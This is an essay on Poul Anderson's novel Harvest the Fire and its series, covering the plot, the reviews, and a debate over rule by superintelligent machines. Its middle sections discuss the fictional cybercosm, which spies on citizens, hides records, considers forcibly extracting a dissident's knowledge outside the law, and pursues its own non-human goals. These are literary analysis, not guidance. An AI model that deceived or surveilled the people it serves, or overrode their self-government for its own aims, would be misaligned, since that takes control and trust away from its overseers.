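# Poul Anderson's Harvest the Fire (1995): a society under benevolent machine guidance

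## The novel and the future history behind it

*Harvest the Fire* is a short science fiction novel by the American writer Poul Anderson, which Tor Books published in October 1995. It is the third of the four Harvest of Stars books. By the time of the story, self-aware machines keep the inner Solar System peaceful and prosperous, and most people are content to live under their guidance. A poet who earns his living as a space pilot helps a band of genetically altered Moon people steal fuel for a colony outside the machines' control.

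Anderson (1926–2001) earned a degree in physics at the University of Minnesota. He wrote about 85 novels and hundreds of stories, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Anderson, Poul*. He won seven Hugo Awards, all for shorter fiction. Members of the World Science Fiction Convention vote on the awards each year.

The novel is short. Author Wars' *Harvest the Fire*, a bibliographic database entry, lists the Tor hardcover at 190 pages. Its note on the book club edition mentions twenty-four pages of interior art, twelve double-page pictures by Vincent Di Fate, which leaves fewer than 170 pages for the text. The first volume of the series, *Harvest of Stars* (1993), has 395 pages, and the second, *The Stars Are Also Fire* (1994), has 413. The last, *The Fleet of Stars* (1997), is also long.

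Anderson did not originally plan to write four books in the series. In *Poul Anderson* (1997), an interview with the trade magazine Locus, he explained that while writing the first, he saw implications it had barely touched. He thought revolutions were under way in cybernetics and biology, and the series draws on both, with human minds running on machines and human bodies redesigned for other worlds. He also described "a libertarian predilection, a prejudice in favor of individual freedom", and a distrust of "large, encompassing systems" that came from reading history and thinking about chaos theory.

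Anderson was not neutral about benevolent machine rule, and reviewers noticed. Publishers Weekly found the first volume, *Harvest of Stars*, close to libertarian in its sympathies and short of its promise. It liked the second, *The Stars Are Also Fire* (1994), much better, praising it for characters who are never so sure of the answers. Publishers Weekly described that book's central problem as whether to call a stable life under kindly superintelligent machines utopia or "comfortable slavery". The novel won the Libertarian Futurist Society's 1995 Prometheus Award for best novel (Grossberg 2025, *Sequels, part 5*). *Harvest the Fire* takes up the same problem after the machines' order has had more time to settle.

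### The history before the story

Anderson puts most of what a newcomer needs into the prologue. Jesse Nicol, a poet who cannot write, is drifting around Earth when he comes upon an old quivira, a virtual reality machine, and uses it to talk with a simulation of Jorge Luis Borges, the twentieth-century Argentine writer. The scene introduces the cybercosm, the self-aware network of machine intelligences that in practice steers the inner Solar System. It creates the simulation by searching its databases "to synthesize a personality and a setting". Paul Shackley, who rereads Anderson chapter by chapter on the blog Poul Anderson Appreciation and quotes him by page number, describes the scene in *Harvest The Fire* (2012). He adds that Anderson never makes clear whether the simulated Borges is conscious during the conversation.

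Nicol tells Borges the story of the preceding centuries, hoping it will give him something to write about. Shackley sets out its main events in *Harvest of Stars: Summary* (2026). The story starts with Fireball Enterprises, a private company that opened space to settlement by lowering the cost of launching people and cargo. People moved to the Moon, but no woman could carry a pregnancy to term in its weak gravity, so genetic engineers designed the Lunarians, a human variety able to live and have children there. The first Lunarians were born to Dagny Beynac, a granddaughter of Fireball's founder, Anson Guthrie.

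Lunarians are one kind of metamorph, Anderson's word for a member of any genetically engineered human variety. Laboratories on Earth produced others for war, industry and science. These included Titans with the strength and endurance for infantry, Drylanders whose bodies store water, Chemos who tolerate radiation and pollution, and big-headed Intellects. The Lunarians' way of life diverged most from that of ordinary humans. They made their own language, and their lords, the Selenarchs, built castles and ruled domains. Earth meanwhile acquired a common government, the World Federation, with a police force called the Peace Authority. In Shackley's chronology for Poul Anderson Appreciation (2021), the Moon at this stage cooperates with the Federation but cannot control its own Lunarians.

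Engineers also learned to copy a human personality into an artificial neural network. Anderson calls such a copy a download. It thinks and remembers as the person did, and it can outlive the body by centuries. Guthrie's download kept directing Fireball long after the man died. Downloads can also be duplicated, and much of the first volume concerns a second Guthrie that a North American police state acquires.

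The Lunarians won independence from the Federation and spread to Mars, the asteroids and the outer moons. Then Fireball and one of the Selenarchs, Rinndalir, went to war with the Federation, for reasons that Nicol's summary omits. Guthrie's download led the dissidents to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system. Lunarians settled the asteroids there. The Terrans, the series' term for unaltered humans, settled a planet named Demeter, though they knew that another planet would collide with it in about a thousand years.

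With its most determined opponents gone, the Federation took back the Moon. Then, in a step important to the plot of *Harvest the Fire*, it moved an abandoned space colony into lunar orbit so that Terran women living on the Moon could give birth there. This got around the biological obstacle that had led to the Lunarians' creation and had protected their hold on the Moon. In time, Terrans outnumbered them on the one world they had been made for.

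Conscious artificial intelligence came next and took over its own improvement. A single conscious machine is called a sophotect. *Derring-Do on the Moon and Beyond* (2017), on the reader's blog kirkwood40, describes sophotects as autonomous minds that act through robot bodies and do the work that humans no longer want to do. Together they make up the cybercosm, which can also take in downloads. The Teramind is the highest intelligence within this network. Some reviews and blurbs use "Teramind" for the whole network, which blurs a distinction the story needs, since the machines the characters deal with rank well below the Teramind. A few living people, the synnoionts, serve as interfaces between humanity and the cybercosm. The World Federation remains the formal government of Earth and the Moon.

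Shackley describes the resulting society, in *Harvest of Stars: Summary II* (2026), as stable, peaceful and prosperous but "neither fulfilled nor content". The discontent is strongest among the Lunarians, who have an outlet in Proserpina, a large, dense asteroid with a rich iron core and an orbit that lasts two million years. It is now moving from the Kuiper Belt, the zone of icy bodies beyond Neptune, toward the much more distant Oort Cloud, and from its surface the Sun is only the brightest of the stars. *The Stars Are Also Fire* recounts its discovery. Lunarians settled it between that book and this one, and they live there outside the cybercosm's control.

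Anderson told some of this history out of order. Half of the second volume covers the founding of the Lunarian people, before the main action of the first, and the first volume's closing chapters at Alpha Centauri take place after the second volume's main story. *Harvest the Fire* is simpler. It covers a single period, after all the events above, and stays close to its few characters. Readers of the series learn that human beings have by now colonized three more planets around other stars, where they grow new living bodies for downloads. Nicol has not heard this, and he and his contemporaries believe that the human adventure is closer to its end than it is.

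### The people and the plot

The novel has four main characters. Jesse Nicol (spelled "Nichol" in some reviews and blurbs) is a Terran poet who finds nothing left to write about. He flies for Lunarian employers on the Moon, and some of the routes require higher accelerations than Lunarians can easily bear. Falaire, a Lunarian of Selenarch descent, is his colleague and lover. Lirion has returned to the Moon from Proserpina and leads the conspiracy. Venator was the cybercosm's agent in the second volume, where he thought his task was "to hold chaos at bay". He is now a download that the cybercosm has absorbed and can wake when it needs him.

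Proserpina is short of energy because it lacks antimatter, the most concentrated fuel available, which releases its energy on contact with ordinary matter. The Federation has stockpiled all that it expects to need and will not share. Lirion plans to steal a shipment with the help of a Lunarian secret society called the Scaine Croi, or "the Loose Knife". The cybercosm suspects something and revives Venator, installing him, according to Kirkus Reviews' *Harvest the Fire*, in a box with eye stalks. The conspirators need a Terran pilot, so Falaire maneuvers Nicol into believing that he has killed one of them. Thinking himself a murderer and in their power, he agrees to help hijack the ship that carries the antimatter. Venator overhears the plan from a hidden cupboard, but Lirion catches him before he can report it. On the voyage out, Nicol finds the captive Venator. By now he knows that the Lunarians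 have deceived him and that the murder was a sham, but he refuses the chance to change sides and stays with the Lunarians on his own terms. The hijacking succeeds, Proserpina gets its fuel, and at the end Nicol imagines himself as the colony's poet.

### Reception

Kirkus summarized nearly the whole plot and called the book a "mediocre short story" filled out with "updates, recaps, and philosophizing". The complaint about recaps is partly fair. The prologue runs from page 9 to page 31 in the paperback, about an eighth of the volume, and mostly brings the reader up to date, though a reader who starts with the third book will probably be grateful for it. The philosophizing is harder to fault, because the argument over what the machines' peace is worth is the main reason to read the novel.

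Booklist, the American Library Association's review magazine, took the other side. Its reviewer wrote that the novel "spellbindingly demonstrates the complex rivalry between human and machine", a line used to sell the e-book on Open Road Media's *Harvest the Fire* page. The novelist Michael Swanwick called it "fast, elegant, and visionary", as quoted on Fantastic Fiction's *Harvest the Fire* page. Publishers choose such quotations because they are favorable, so they count for less than a full review. Russell Letson reviewed the book in Locus in October 1995 and Tom Easton in Analog the following March.

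Later readers have been kinder than Kirkus on the whole. Shackley, in *Harvest The Fire II* (2012), called it "an excellent addition" to the series and liked how quick and elegiac it was compared with the longer books around it. He also said that he shares Anderson's preference for risky self-determination over comfortable control, which probably made him more sympathetic to the book. The kirkwood40 reviewer, who has no such stake, gives it two and a half stars and rates it as above-average pulp fiction. This reviewer's criticism is the opposite of Kirkus's, that the story is too thin for its themes and that a longer book with more characters would have explored them further. This objection seems fairer than Kirkus's, because Anderson has only a few conversations in which to sketch the social order Nicol rejects, and he gives little room to the people who are happy in it.

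The series as a whole is more highly regarded than the novel. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction counts it among Anderson's outstanding work and treats it as a summing-up of his career, in which he tried every kind of story he could tell. But it also finds an "oddly resentful sense of disenchantment" in the books.

Award voters classed *Harvest the Fire* as a novella, a category for works between a short story and a novel. It came fifth in the 1996 Locus readers' poll, according to Science Fiction Awards Database's *Locus Awards 1996*, one place ahead of Allen Steele's "The Death of Captain Future", which won that year's Hugo. Anderson's novella did not make the Hugo ballot, although Author Wars credits it with a nomination. The Hugo Awards' *1996 Hugo and Campbell Award Winners* (1996) shows that it received fourteen nominating votes, while the lowest of the five finalists received thirty-one.

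John C. Wright borrowed from the series for his trilogy The Golden Age, which also takes place in a far future full of superhuman machine minds. Wright calls them Sophotechs, and in Wright's *Interview from 2018*, with Gabe Mamola, he said that the word was "stolen, with a difference of a single letter" from Anderson's sophotects. In Wright's *Harvest of Stars*, which recommends the first two Anderson volumes to his readers, he admitted that he had also copied from the first "as much as I dared". But he changed the character of the machines, or at least how he saw them. He told Mamola that if he rewrote his trilogy as a fantasy, the Sophotechs would be "tame genii or else benevolent angelic powers".

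## The case for the machines' peace, and how it is kept

Anderson has Venator, whose name is Latin for "hunter", defend the machines' order. In *The Stars Are Also Fire* he was a living man who tracked people for the cybercosm. Gary McGath (1995), reviewing that book in the newsletter Prometheus, compared him to Javert, the policeman who hounds the hero of *Les Misérables*. Grossberg and Varga, in *Space exploration, A.I. and freedom*, call him "surprisingly benevolent". Both descriptions fit, because Venator hunts people for a system he believes is good for them.

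As a download in *Harvest the Fire*, he is "a set of ongoing electrophotonic processes in a neural network" and perceives through the sensors of whatever machine carries him. On page 63 he asks himself who "in their right minds" would want the old world back. He then lists what it contained: war, poverty, rampant crime, disease, famine, a "cancerously swelling population", the need to work however nasty or deadening the job, mass lunacy, private misery, and death in less than a hundred years. Shackley discusses the passage in *O Brave New World?* (2015) and says he would call a world without these things a utopia.

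The history in the series supports Venator's case. The World Federation formed after a war called the Great Jihad, chaos on Earth and the collapse of the United Nations. The age of private space companies did not benefit everyone. In the second volume, people at Dagny Beynac's home on the Moon discuss the "Low World", the great majority in every country who "can find no real place" in a high-technology civilization. Fireball offered its employees exciting work and high pay, but they were a minority of humanity.

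By Nicol's time the change is so complete that people have half forgotten the old evils. When he looks for a comparison for his guilt over the supposed murder, he settles on cancer, an "archaic symbol". The human population of the Solar System is now shrinking, and machines support all of it. A passage in *The Stars Are Also Fire* describes people all over Earth as "free of want, sickness, fear, mind-numbing toil of body or brain". Shackley quotes it in *Freedom From Want, Freedom To Choose* (2021) and remarks that readers tend to dismiss this background because Anderson does, by writing about the people it fails to satisfy. The warning is fair for *Harvest the Fire*, which is nearly all about such people.

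Venator's case is weaker on private misery, since Nicol has plenty of it. His question is also loaded, because asking who in their right mind would want the old world assumes that no sane person could dissent. He then calls the metamorphs and their few unaltered allies "malcontents" and "troublemakers", the Lunarians above all, though he thinks some of the others are more dangerous because they are less obvious. In *Malcontents And Troublemakers* (2026), Shackley asks what exactly they endanger. Venator's list does not answer this, because Lirion and his friends want fuel, which they could be given without bringing back famine.

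Venator could reply that the Lunarians have earned some suspicion. One of Dagny Beynac's grandsons, Erann, murdered the Governor of Luna, and when she worked out what he had done, he neither denied it nor repented. A government responsible for everyone's safety would have reason to watch people like Erann. The machines' case depends as much on how they watch people, and what else they do to keep the peace, as on the list of evils.

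### How the machines govern

Most people's contentment rests on the economy. Robots and sophotects make what people need, and each person receives a citizen's credit, an income that does not depend on having a job. Anderson calls this "a postcapitalist economy", though it still includes private ventures. The credit does not cover the cost of living everywhere. When Nicol considers moving to the Moon, he reckons that the fare will take most of his small savings and that living there costs more, so he will need paid work to avoid poverty. Shackley objects, in *Postcapitalism?* (2015), that an economy is still capitalist if it leaves anyone to choose between poverty and employment. Venator lists poverty and compulsory work as things of the past. That may be true on Earth, but Nicol's sums show that a person who wants to live elsewhere can still face both.

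Humans hold the offices of the World Federation, whose Covenant guarantees privacy. Sophotects and intelligent metamorphs have full legal rights. Victoria Varga, reviewing the second volume in 1994, mentions "a great deal of personal freedom" but adds that a vast computer network runs the world to perfection. In *The Fleet of Stars*, set later, one North American republic still elects its mayors, and its people live in the woods by old customs. They are allowed to stay because they look after the forest. If they stopped, robots and sophotects would replace them.

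Venator, speaking for the Federation, denies that the cybercosm controls it. Shackley does not believe him, and the plot supports Shackley's view. When the machines suspect a conspiracy, an aspect of the central intelligence briefs Venator and considers with him whether to break the law. A human government that really ruled would make that decision itself. The Lyudovites, a movement whose name echoes the Luddites, had wanted to prevent this situation. They demanded that people "keep humanity in charge" and never build a fully conscious artificial intelligence. They rebelled and lost, as Shackley recounts in *Lyudovites* (2021).

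The authorities watch people mostly through ordinary conveniences. Homes contain machines called maintainors, which the Peace Authority can use to spy on residents. Anderson introduces maintainors at the start of the first volume, before the machines rule. The citizen's credit, the payment that frees people from drudgery, also seems to leave a trail that helps the authorities find them. In *The Fleet of Stars*, a person can stay hidden by using cash and leaving the credit undrawn.

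The Covenant's promise of privacy is weaker than it looks. In the second volume Ian Kenmuir, a space pilot whom Venator is hunting, swallows a drink containing an artificial virus that multiplies in his blood, tracks his movements and transmits everything he says or hears to listeners. Kenmuir and his companion Aleka Kame have broken no law. McGath points out that they begin the book reasonably satisfied with the system and lose their trust in it only when it pursues them for asking questions. Kenmuir has read arguments that the Covenant should be amended because its authors lived in another era.

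They were asking about Proserpina. A Lunarian leader named Niolente had sent missions into deep space before the Federation took back the Moon, and the Peace Authority then seized her databases. Before releasing them, officials claimed that some files had been wiped by accident, which few could have found plausible. For generations the authorities hid the existence of a world where Lunarians could live beyond the government's reach, so even a citizen free to go anywhere would not have known to go there. In the fourth volume, the cybercosm moves from hiding facts to inventing them.

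Energy gives the machines a more direct kind of control. They used to make antimatter on Mercury, where no living thing has ever been. Installations on the surface and in orbit concentrated sunlight until its photons struck the particles in atomic nuclei hard enough to create matter and antimatter. Magnetic fields then drew the positive and negative particles into separate stores. The Federation shut down this large, fully automatic industry once the stockpile seemed large enough for a stable economy.

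Kirkus Reviews took this as the machines restricting the Lunarians' sources of energy. Anderson's explanation is less sinister and makes economic sense: a society that does not intend to grow does not need a growing supply of fuel. But the planners considered only their own society's needs when they decided how much was enough. Proserpina's settlers had brought antimatter with them and could not make more, so a decision that did Earth no harm left them with a dwindling supply. When Lirion asks for a shipment, Venator refuses.

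The Federation had used energy in this way before the machines took over. In Dagny Beynac's time, it kept the Moon's helium-3, a fuel for fusion power, as a government monopoly, and her son Brandir considered seizing the extraction works. The cybercosm inherited the policy of monopolizing an essential fuel, along with the temptation this creates for Lunarians to seize it.

The cybercosm relies on people, or on minds that used to be human, for work that policy and machinery cannot do. Chuan, a synnoiont in *The Fleet of Stars*, tries to manage the political conflicts of Mars, and Venator handles investigations. Venator's view of human nature explains why a network of superior intelligences would need him. In *The Stars Are Also Fire* he reflects that the human mind has "its own dark mathematics", which does not follow logic or causality. Other characters speak of "sociotechnic equations" that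 forecast how a society will develop. Such equations may work for populations, but they are little help in predicting what one Lunarian with a secret will do, and a hunter who was once human presumably has a better chance.

### The briefing on Lirion

The first chapter shows the system handling a single case. Venator, who does not yet have a robot body, confers with an aspect of the central intelligence. Their exchange opens on page 34 with the announcement that "our great peace lies once more under threat". Shackley quotes from it in two posts, *Peace* and *Lirion* (2026).

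The threat does not come from Earth. The intelligence reports that little active hostility remains there, and that what remains is a matter of ideas and feelings, "ill organized where it is organized at all", with almost no resources. This is meant as good news, but it also shows that the cybercosm keeps track of people who merely dislike it and counts their weakness among its successes.

The colony on Proserpina has so far done nothing to the Federation, but its success shows the Lunarians who stayed behind "that their old wild ways are still alive, still free". The intelligence considers that knowledge dangerous in itself. Lirion's return to the Moon has made the machines suspicious, but they do not know what he intends.

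On page 39 the intelligence admits that it is tempted to seize Lirion and "brainphase his knowledge out of him, legality or no", which evidently means extracting what he knows without his consent. It holds back because Lirion probably has a means of killing himself first, "such as blowing his skull to bits", and because nobody can tell what his disappearance might set off. Venator adds that Lirion, if left free, may provide "a spoor to follow" into the heart of the conspiracy. He plans to seek Lirion out to see whether he does.

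None of these reasons concerns Lirion's rights. Shackley concludes that the cybercosm has "unequivocally identified itself as the villain". That is a harsh verdict for an act that the machines consider but do not commit. Human police forces have committed such acts, and the word "temptation" suggests that the intelligence knows there is something to resist. Still, the passage damages the case for the order, because people who cannot remove their rulers depend on those rulers to restrain themselves. Here the machines hold back because of a calculation of risk, and they might have decided differently with a less careful suspect.

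The machines behaved better at the end of the previous book, where they used the forces of the state to hunt Kenmuir down but then tried only to persuade him. Shackley, in *Surprises And Inconclusiveness* (2018), saw this as a fundamental moral change from how governments used to treat their opponents. Sean Brooks, a regular commenter on the blog, also noticed how gently they handled Kenmuir, but warned that their deception could in principle lead them to force. The briefing on Lirion supports Brooks's warning. The machines could be gentle with Kenmuir because he was alone and in their power, whereas Lirion has a colony behind him.

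### What the cybercosm wants for itself

Venator's list explains why human beings might want the peace, but not why the machines want it. When Lirion tells him that the cybercosm has "its own ends, which are not remotely human", Venator privately agrees, thinking, "How could they be?"

*The Stars Are Also Fire* describes these ends on page 546, a passage that Shackley summarizes in *Two Ways* (2015). Sophotects can reproduce in any kind of matter and do not need planets. They will spread from galaxy to galaxy, slower than light, and stay in communication. They will eventually face the end of the universe, and they have a plan for each of the two forms it might take.

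The sophotects will never die, whether the universe keeps expanding or collapses. If it keeps expanding, its stars will burn out and its energy will spread too thinly to do any work, which physicists call heat death. The sophotects will then live on the energy that black holes and particles release as they disintegrate. If the universe collapses, only a finite time remains before the final singularity, the point at which density becomes infinite, but the sophotects expect to fit an infinite number of thoughts into that time. This is mathematically possible if thinking keeps getting faster, for example if the first thought takes half of the remaining time, the next a quarter, the next an eighth and so on.

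According to Shackley's *Poul Anderson's Two AI Future Histories* (2017), the intelligences of the Solar System lose interest in the outside universe and turn inward because they find that every new phenomenon fits their Theory of Everything. This seems at odds with their wanting to fill the galaxies, but the two accounts can be reconciled, since a mind that lives entirely in its own thoughts still needs matter and energy to think, and a great deal of both to think forever. In *The Fleet of Stars*, Chuan describes the advanced sophotect as "pure mind", which pursues truth, goodness and beauty without any instincts underneath.

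These aims alter the argument for machine rule. A line in the second volume reads: "Surely sophotectic intelligence superior to the human knew what was best for humanity." It may well know, but whether it acts on that knowledge depends on its aims. Shackley contrasts the sophotects with the giant computers in Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot*, which run the world economy for the good of humanity because people built them to. Anderson's sophotects choose their own purposes. McGath believed that the Teramind truly seeks the best for mankind but insists that nobody go beyond its reach. Shackley thinks that it keeps society stable for the sake of its cosmic plans, which require it to control, or at least predict, everything else that happens. Venator's unspoken answer to Lirion favors Shackley's reading but leaves room for McGath's, since the machines may be fond of humanity and still put their own future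 first.

It is less clear why a plan on this scale would be threatened by a small colony that is running out of fuel. Shackley suspects that Anderson set up the conflict for the sake of a story, since a universe has room for everyone. An answer to him is that Venator calls the human mind "chaotic", and in a mathematically chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow into enormous ones later. The sophotects are planning for all of future time, so even a few thousand people at the edge of the Solar System have time to make a difference that no one can calculate. At the end of the second volume, Venator says only that the Lunarians' spread into the outer Solar System is a new factor that the cybercosm must take into account.

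## The case of the poet and the Lunarians

The people who upset the cybercosm's calculations in *Harvest the Fire* have different motives. Jesse Nicol wants something worth writing about, while the Lunarians Lirion and Falaire want their people to govern themselves. They end up on the same ship because the Lunarians need a pilot.

### A poet with nothing to write about

Nicol states his complaint most fully in chapter 4, which goes back to his time on Earth before he worked on the Moon. He is staying on a shiptown in the Pacific with the Lahui Kuikawa, a community of humans and Keiki Moana, seals that genetic engineers made intelligent. On page 83, in a passage that Poul Anderson Appreciation quotes, he asks what sense there is in writing imitations of the *Odyssey*, *The Trojan Women*, *Hamlet*, *The Waste Land* or *Elegy at Jupiter*. Anderson invented the last of these, a classic written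 between our time and Nicol's.

Those works, he says, dealt with "love, strife, triumph, grief, terror, mystery". Their authors wrote in the language of a people and its gods, or of people "who'd lost their gods but were gaining a universe". In the centuries since, writers, composers, artists and even scientists have produced only variations. They keep trying to revive something that was "worn-out before their grandparents were born".

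Nicol has plenty of new material. He says all this on a floating town where people "swim down the sunset road with the Keiki", intelligent seals of a kind Homer never had to write about. His trouble is that little depends on any of it, since his age has no gods and, as far as he knows, no universe left to gain. The invented title helps explain what he means, because it suggests that poets could still write great work when people were first reaching the outer planets.

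The works Nicol admires are variations too, which weakens his theory. Euripides took the women of Troy from the same body of legend as Homer, Shakespeare reworked an old Danish story, and Eliot built much of *The Waste Land* out of quotations. Nicol could answer that these writers had lived through something. Euripides staged his play while Athens was at war, and Eliot published his poem four years after the First World War. This argument is better than the one about worn-out forms, and closer to the one Nicol eventually acts on. But it turns the war and private misery on Venator's list of abolished evils into a poet's raw material, and other people would have to suffer them so that he could write.

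In the prologue, Nicol looks for a subject with a machine's help. Shackley's *Harvest The Fire, Prologue* (2015) distinguishes two kinds of virtual reality available to Nicol's contemporaries. A dreambox runs a standard program, which the customer picks from "many millions of different milieus and situations". A quivira works with the cybercosm to create an equally realistic but entirely new scene. Dreamboxes offer many historical figures, but few people still remember Borges, so Nicol has to use a quivira and pay extra for a sophotect to construct him.

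Nicol looks for originality in an odd way, by telling the simulated Borges the true history of the past few centuries as though he had made it up. Borges compliments him on a world "as complete as Tolkien's". Nicol reflects that his account almost is a fiction, because it falls so far short of "the richness of reality". He also has reason to be discouraged, since a sophotect has just simulated, for a fee, a more convincing man of letters than he has become.

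Borges suits the scene. In his story "Pierre Menard, Author of the *Quixote*", a French writer composes passages identical to Cervantes's, and the narrator finds the new version richer than the old. A writer with that sense of humor might have thought an imitation *Odyssey* a sound project. The simulation also mentions *Martín Fierro*, the Argentine verse epic about a gaucho who deserts from a frontier fort, which is closer to what Nicol eventually wants to write.

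Nicol's discontent extends beyond art. On page 52, now working on the Moon, he thinks of the extinct mammoth, saber-tooth and Irish elk. It seems to him that the surviving eagles and tigers, "existing on narrow ranges under strict protection", are not what they should be by nature. The passage suggests that humanity is in the same position. Shackley objects that protection is better than extinction, that every species changes and eventually ends, and that there is no ideal tiger for the living ones to fall short of.

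Nicol's argument requires only a real tiger, not an ideal one. A real tiger has the muscles and instincts to hunt over a large territory, and little use for them in a narrow range. The comparison is weaker for people because, unlike a tiger, they can say whether their surroundings suit them. Nicol admits that most people under the cybercosm find their lives satisfying, so the image describes at most him and a minority like him.

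### What the Lunarians want

The idea that a creature's nature determines what it is meant to be applies more literally to the Lunarians, because engineers designed them to live on the Moon. They are now a minority there. Shackley comments that the Lunarians, having been made different, wanted to live differently.

Those who remain on the Moon live fairly well. Falaire has one large chamber that extends and retracts walls on command, and a robot housekeeper looks after it. The corridor outside looks like starry space, with a constellation above each door to show who lives there. On the surface, a Lunarian walks a leashed moonwolf, an expensive animal adapted to live in a vacuum. The leash perhaps suggests how little room the Moon now has for wildness.

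The Lunarians have lost political power, but not all of them had it to begin with. When the Moon was independent, Selenarchs like Falaire's ancestors ruled it. Lirion's full name is Lirion of Zamok Dragon, and *zamok* is Russian for "castle". Both conspirators speak of freedom for their people, but for families like theirs the old freedom included authority over other Lunarians. Venator's side could reasonably ask what self-rule would mean for Lunarians outside those families.

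Proserpina matters to them because it proves that the old life is still possible, as the cybercosm itself recognized. The colonists live inside the asteroid, in large, colorful caverns where a ceiling can simulate a sky, and they mine the small bodies of the outer regions. The iron core is the source of their industrial wealth, but it also makes the asteroid hard to hollow out, so every new living space takes a great deal of energy to create.

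Lirion tells Venator that "a single large consignment" of antimatter would be enough, because the colonists could use it to "build a fusion-powered factory to make more". This makes both his request and the later theft look more reasonable, since the colonists on Proserpina do not plan to live on Earth's support or by piracy indefinitely. One cargo would free them from dependence on the Federation's stockpile. The cargo also matters to the cybercosm for more than its energy, because whoever controls the fuel controls how fast the colony can grow.

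Still, nobody on Proserpina is starving. The colonists have homes, industry and an independent government, but they lack the means to expand. They don't have the excuse of a thief who steals bread to stay alive. Their case depends on the claim that a society with no room to grow has lost something it is entitled to, and people on Earth, who have chosen a stable economy, have no obvious reason to accept that claim.

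### How the Scaine Croi gets its pilot

Falaire recruits Nicol. Kirkus Reviews (1995) describes her as a former girlfriend whom he meets again on the Moon, while kirkwood40 says she seduces him into the plot. In both accounts, she takes advantage of his trust.

The conspirators trap Nicol with a sham murder, which gives a literal meaning to the secret society's name, the Loose Knife. If he refuses to fly for them, he must face the consequences of a killing.

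The trick works because Nicol has a conscience. He later struggles to put his guilt into words while in bed with Falaire, who helped stage the death and lets him go on believing in it. This deception is the worst thing the dissenters do in the novel, and Nicol has done them no harm. The machines were tempted to break into Lirion's mind but held back, if only out of prudence, while Lirion's people go through with manipulating Nicol's.

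In chapter 6, Falaire and Nicol discuss the hijacking with Lirion, another Lunarian named Seyant, and Hench, an Intellect (one of the big-headed metamorphs). Hench's presence suggests that Venator was right to worry about malcontents less conspicuous than the Lunarians. Venator is watching from inside the cupboard. Kirkus calls what he sees "the blackmail scene", so Venator evidently learns how the conspirators got their pilot as well as why they want one. With his capture, the cybercosm loses the only agent who could confirm its suspicion of a conspiracy.

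The conspirators take Venator with them when they set out after the ship carrying the antimatter. On the way, Nicol spends nearly all his waking hours preparing for his part. He passes some of the rest with Falaire in her cabin, surrounded by an illusion of a moving forest under a night sky, with a breeze that smells of spice. He understands part of his situation, believing that his partners might kill him once he has done his work. He relies for protection on Falaire, the woman who trapped him. Because she is fond of him, he reckons, he can hope for payment in "money, not a bullet or a knife thrust" (p. 138).

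Shackley's *Knife Thrust* (2026) compares the Scaine Croi to SPECTRE, the criminal organization in Ian Fleming's James Bond novels. SPECTRE hires a pilot to deliver a hijacked plane and then has him stabbed. The comparison led to an argument in the comments over whether a secret society can achieve much without a state behind it. Sean Brooks suggested the Black Hand as an example, the Serbian group that plotted the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914. The novelist S. M. Stirling replied that the head of the Black Hand also ran Serbian military intelligence.

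By that standard, the Scaine Croi is closer to the Black Hand than to SPECTRE, because its leader has come from Proserpina and Proserpina will get the fuel. Shackley, in his 2012 post on Poul Anderson Appreciation, described the hijacking as "a crime, or a military action", and the second description fits at least as well. Calling it a military action does not make the treatment of Nicol any better, since it would mean that the Lunarians conscripted a foreigner by fraud into their fight for independence.

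### Proserpina in a dreambox

The conspirators can blackmail their pilot, Nicol, into obeying, but they would also like him to be enthusiastic. So during the voyage, Falaire puts him into a dreambox that simulates Proserpina. He first sees it from space, in light almost twice as strong as moonlight on the Pacific island of Nauru, and makes out surface features and the colony's lights. Then he goes underground, where people live beneath artificial skies and engineers are opening new caverns. Captains back from the comets sit in taverns. Two Lunarians in spacesuits fight a duel to the death with swords.

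The simulation suits him almost perfectly. He had said that great literature needs strife, triumph, terror and mystery, and Proserpina seems to have all of them. The duel is presumably there to attract him, but it is also the strongest argument against the place. Proserpina may offer real freedom, but it lets its people settle quarrels by killing each other, and some will die young as a result. That is one of the evils the machines' peace was meant to end.

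The method is also somewhat comic, because Nicol despises imitations and is won over by one, shown to him by someone who needs his services. It comes from a dreambox, the device for standard programs, and not even from a quivira. He has never been to Proserpina, so his idea of it depends on scenes that suit the conspirators, whom he has already misjudged once.

### Nicol's choice

Nicol discovers Venator aboard the ship and learns that he has killed no one. By chapter 14 the conspirators have the antimatter, and Nicol is holding them and Venator at gunpoint. He can call the Peace Authority, which will send a ship to arrest the Lunarians, but he chooses to go with them to Proserpina and take Venator along as an unwilling accomplice.

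The kirkwood40 reviewer says that the poet joins the plotters on his own terms, and the scene with the gun illustrates this. Until now, other people have arranged his decisions for him. Here he knows the facts and nobody can force him, so the choice is his in a way that his agreement to fly the ship was not. The murder was a sham and the Lunarians had coerced him, so he would have a good defense if he turned them in, and he could probably go back to his old life. His decision to give this up is the best evidence in the book that his discontent is sincere.

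But Nicol gains his freedom by using Venator, a conscious mind with loyalties of his own. Nicol has just been made to serve a plot against his will, and he treats Venator the same way. One can argue that Venator, as a police agent, took his chances. Even so, Nicol does not seem to have learned from the Lunarians' treatment of him that people should not use each other like this.

Kirkus explains Nicol's decision politically, as a preference for helping the Lunarians' "bid for freedom despite their shabby treatment of him". When the others ask Nicol for his reasons, he talks about poetry. He hopes to join the bards who are singing of Proserpina's heroic age, and he names four predecessors (p. 190). He says that Homer sang of an age already past, Shakespeare wrote about Cleopatra and Macbeth, FitzGerald drew on Omar Khayyam, and Kipling told about India. Nicol helps the Lunarians win self-rule,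 but his stated reason for joining them is that they will make a good subject, and he does not discuss who is entitled to the antimatter.

Nicol evidently chose these names because each of them drew on a time or culture that was not wholly his own. He needs the precedent because he will be a Terran writing about Lunarians. But the list fits poorly with his earlier argument, since if Homer could sing of a bygone age, a poet on peaceful Earth could do so too, with far better records. FitzGerald's most famous poem freely translates Persian verses that were several centuries old, so it is the sort of variation on old material that Nicol had dismissed on the shiptown.

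The poet might reply that Homer's listeners still knew what war was, and that a poet needs an audience for whom such things are real. He would have one on Proserpina. This is probably the most defensible version of his position, and it explains why he has to go there in person even though the cybercosm could supply any setting he is willing to pay for.

Shackley has no doubt that the theft was right, and he applies to Proserpina a line from Shelley that Anderson had quoted in an earlier book, "The world's great age begins anew". The line opens the final chorus of *Hellas*, which becomes less confident as it goes on. Shelley promises another Argo, another Orpheus and a new Ulysses, so the new age repeats the old stories, and he ends by pleading that hate and death not return. That worry also applies to Proserpina, where the colonists fight duels with swords.

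Nicol expects to be an outsider on Proserpina, and he thinks the pain of it might give his life and work some meaning. He intends to write about the stars, the comets, and a universe that is indifferent to human beings but inhabited by them. When the novel ends, he is still an aspiring poet.

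## Where the two sides part

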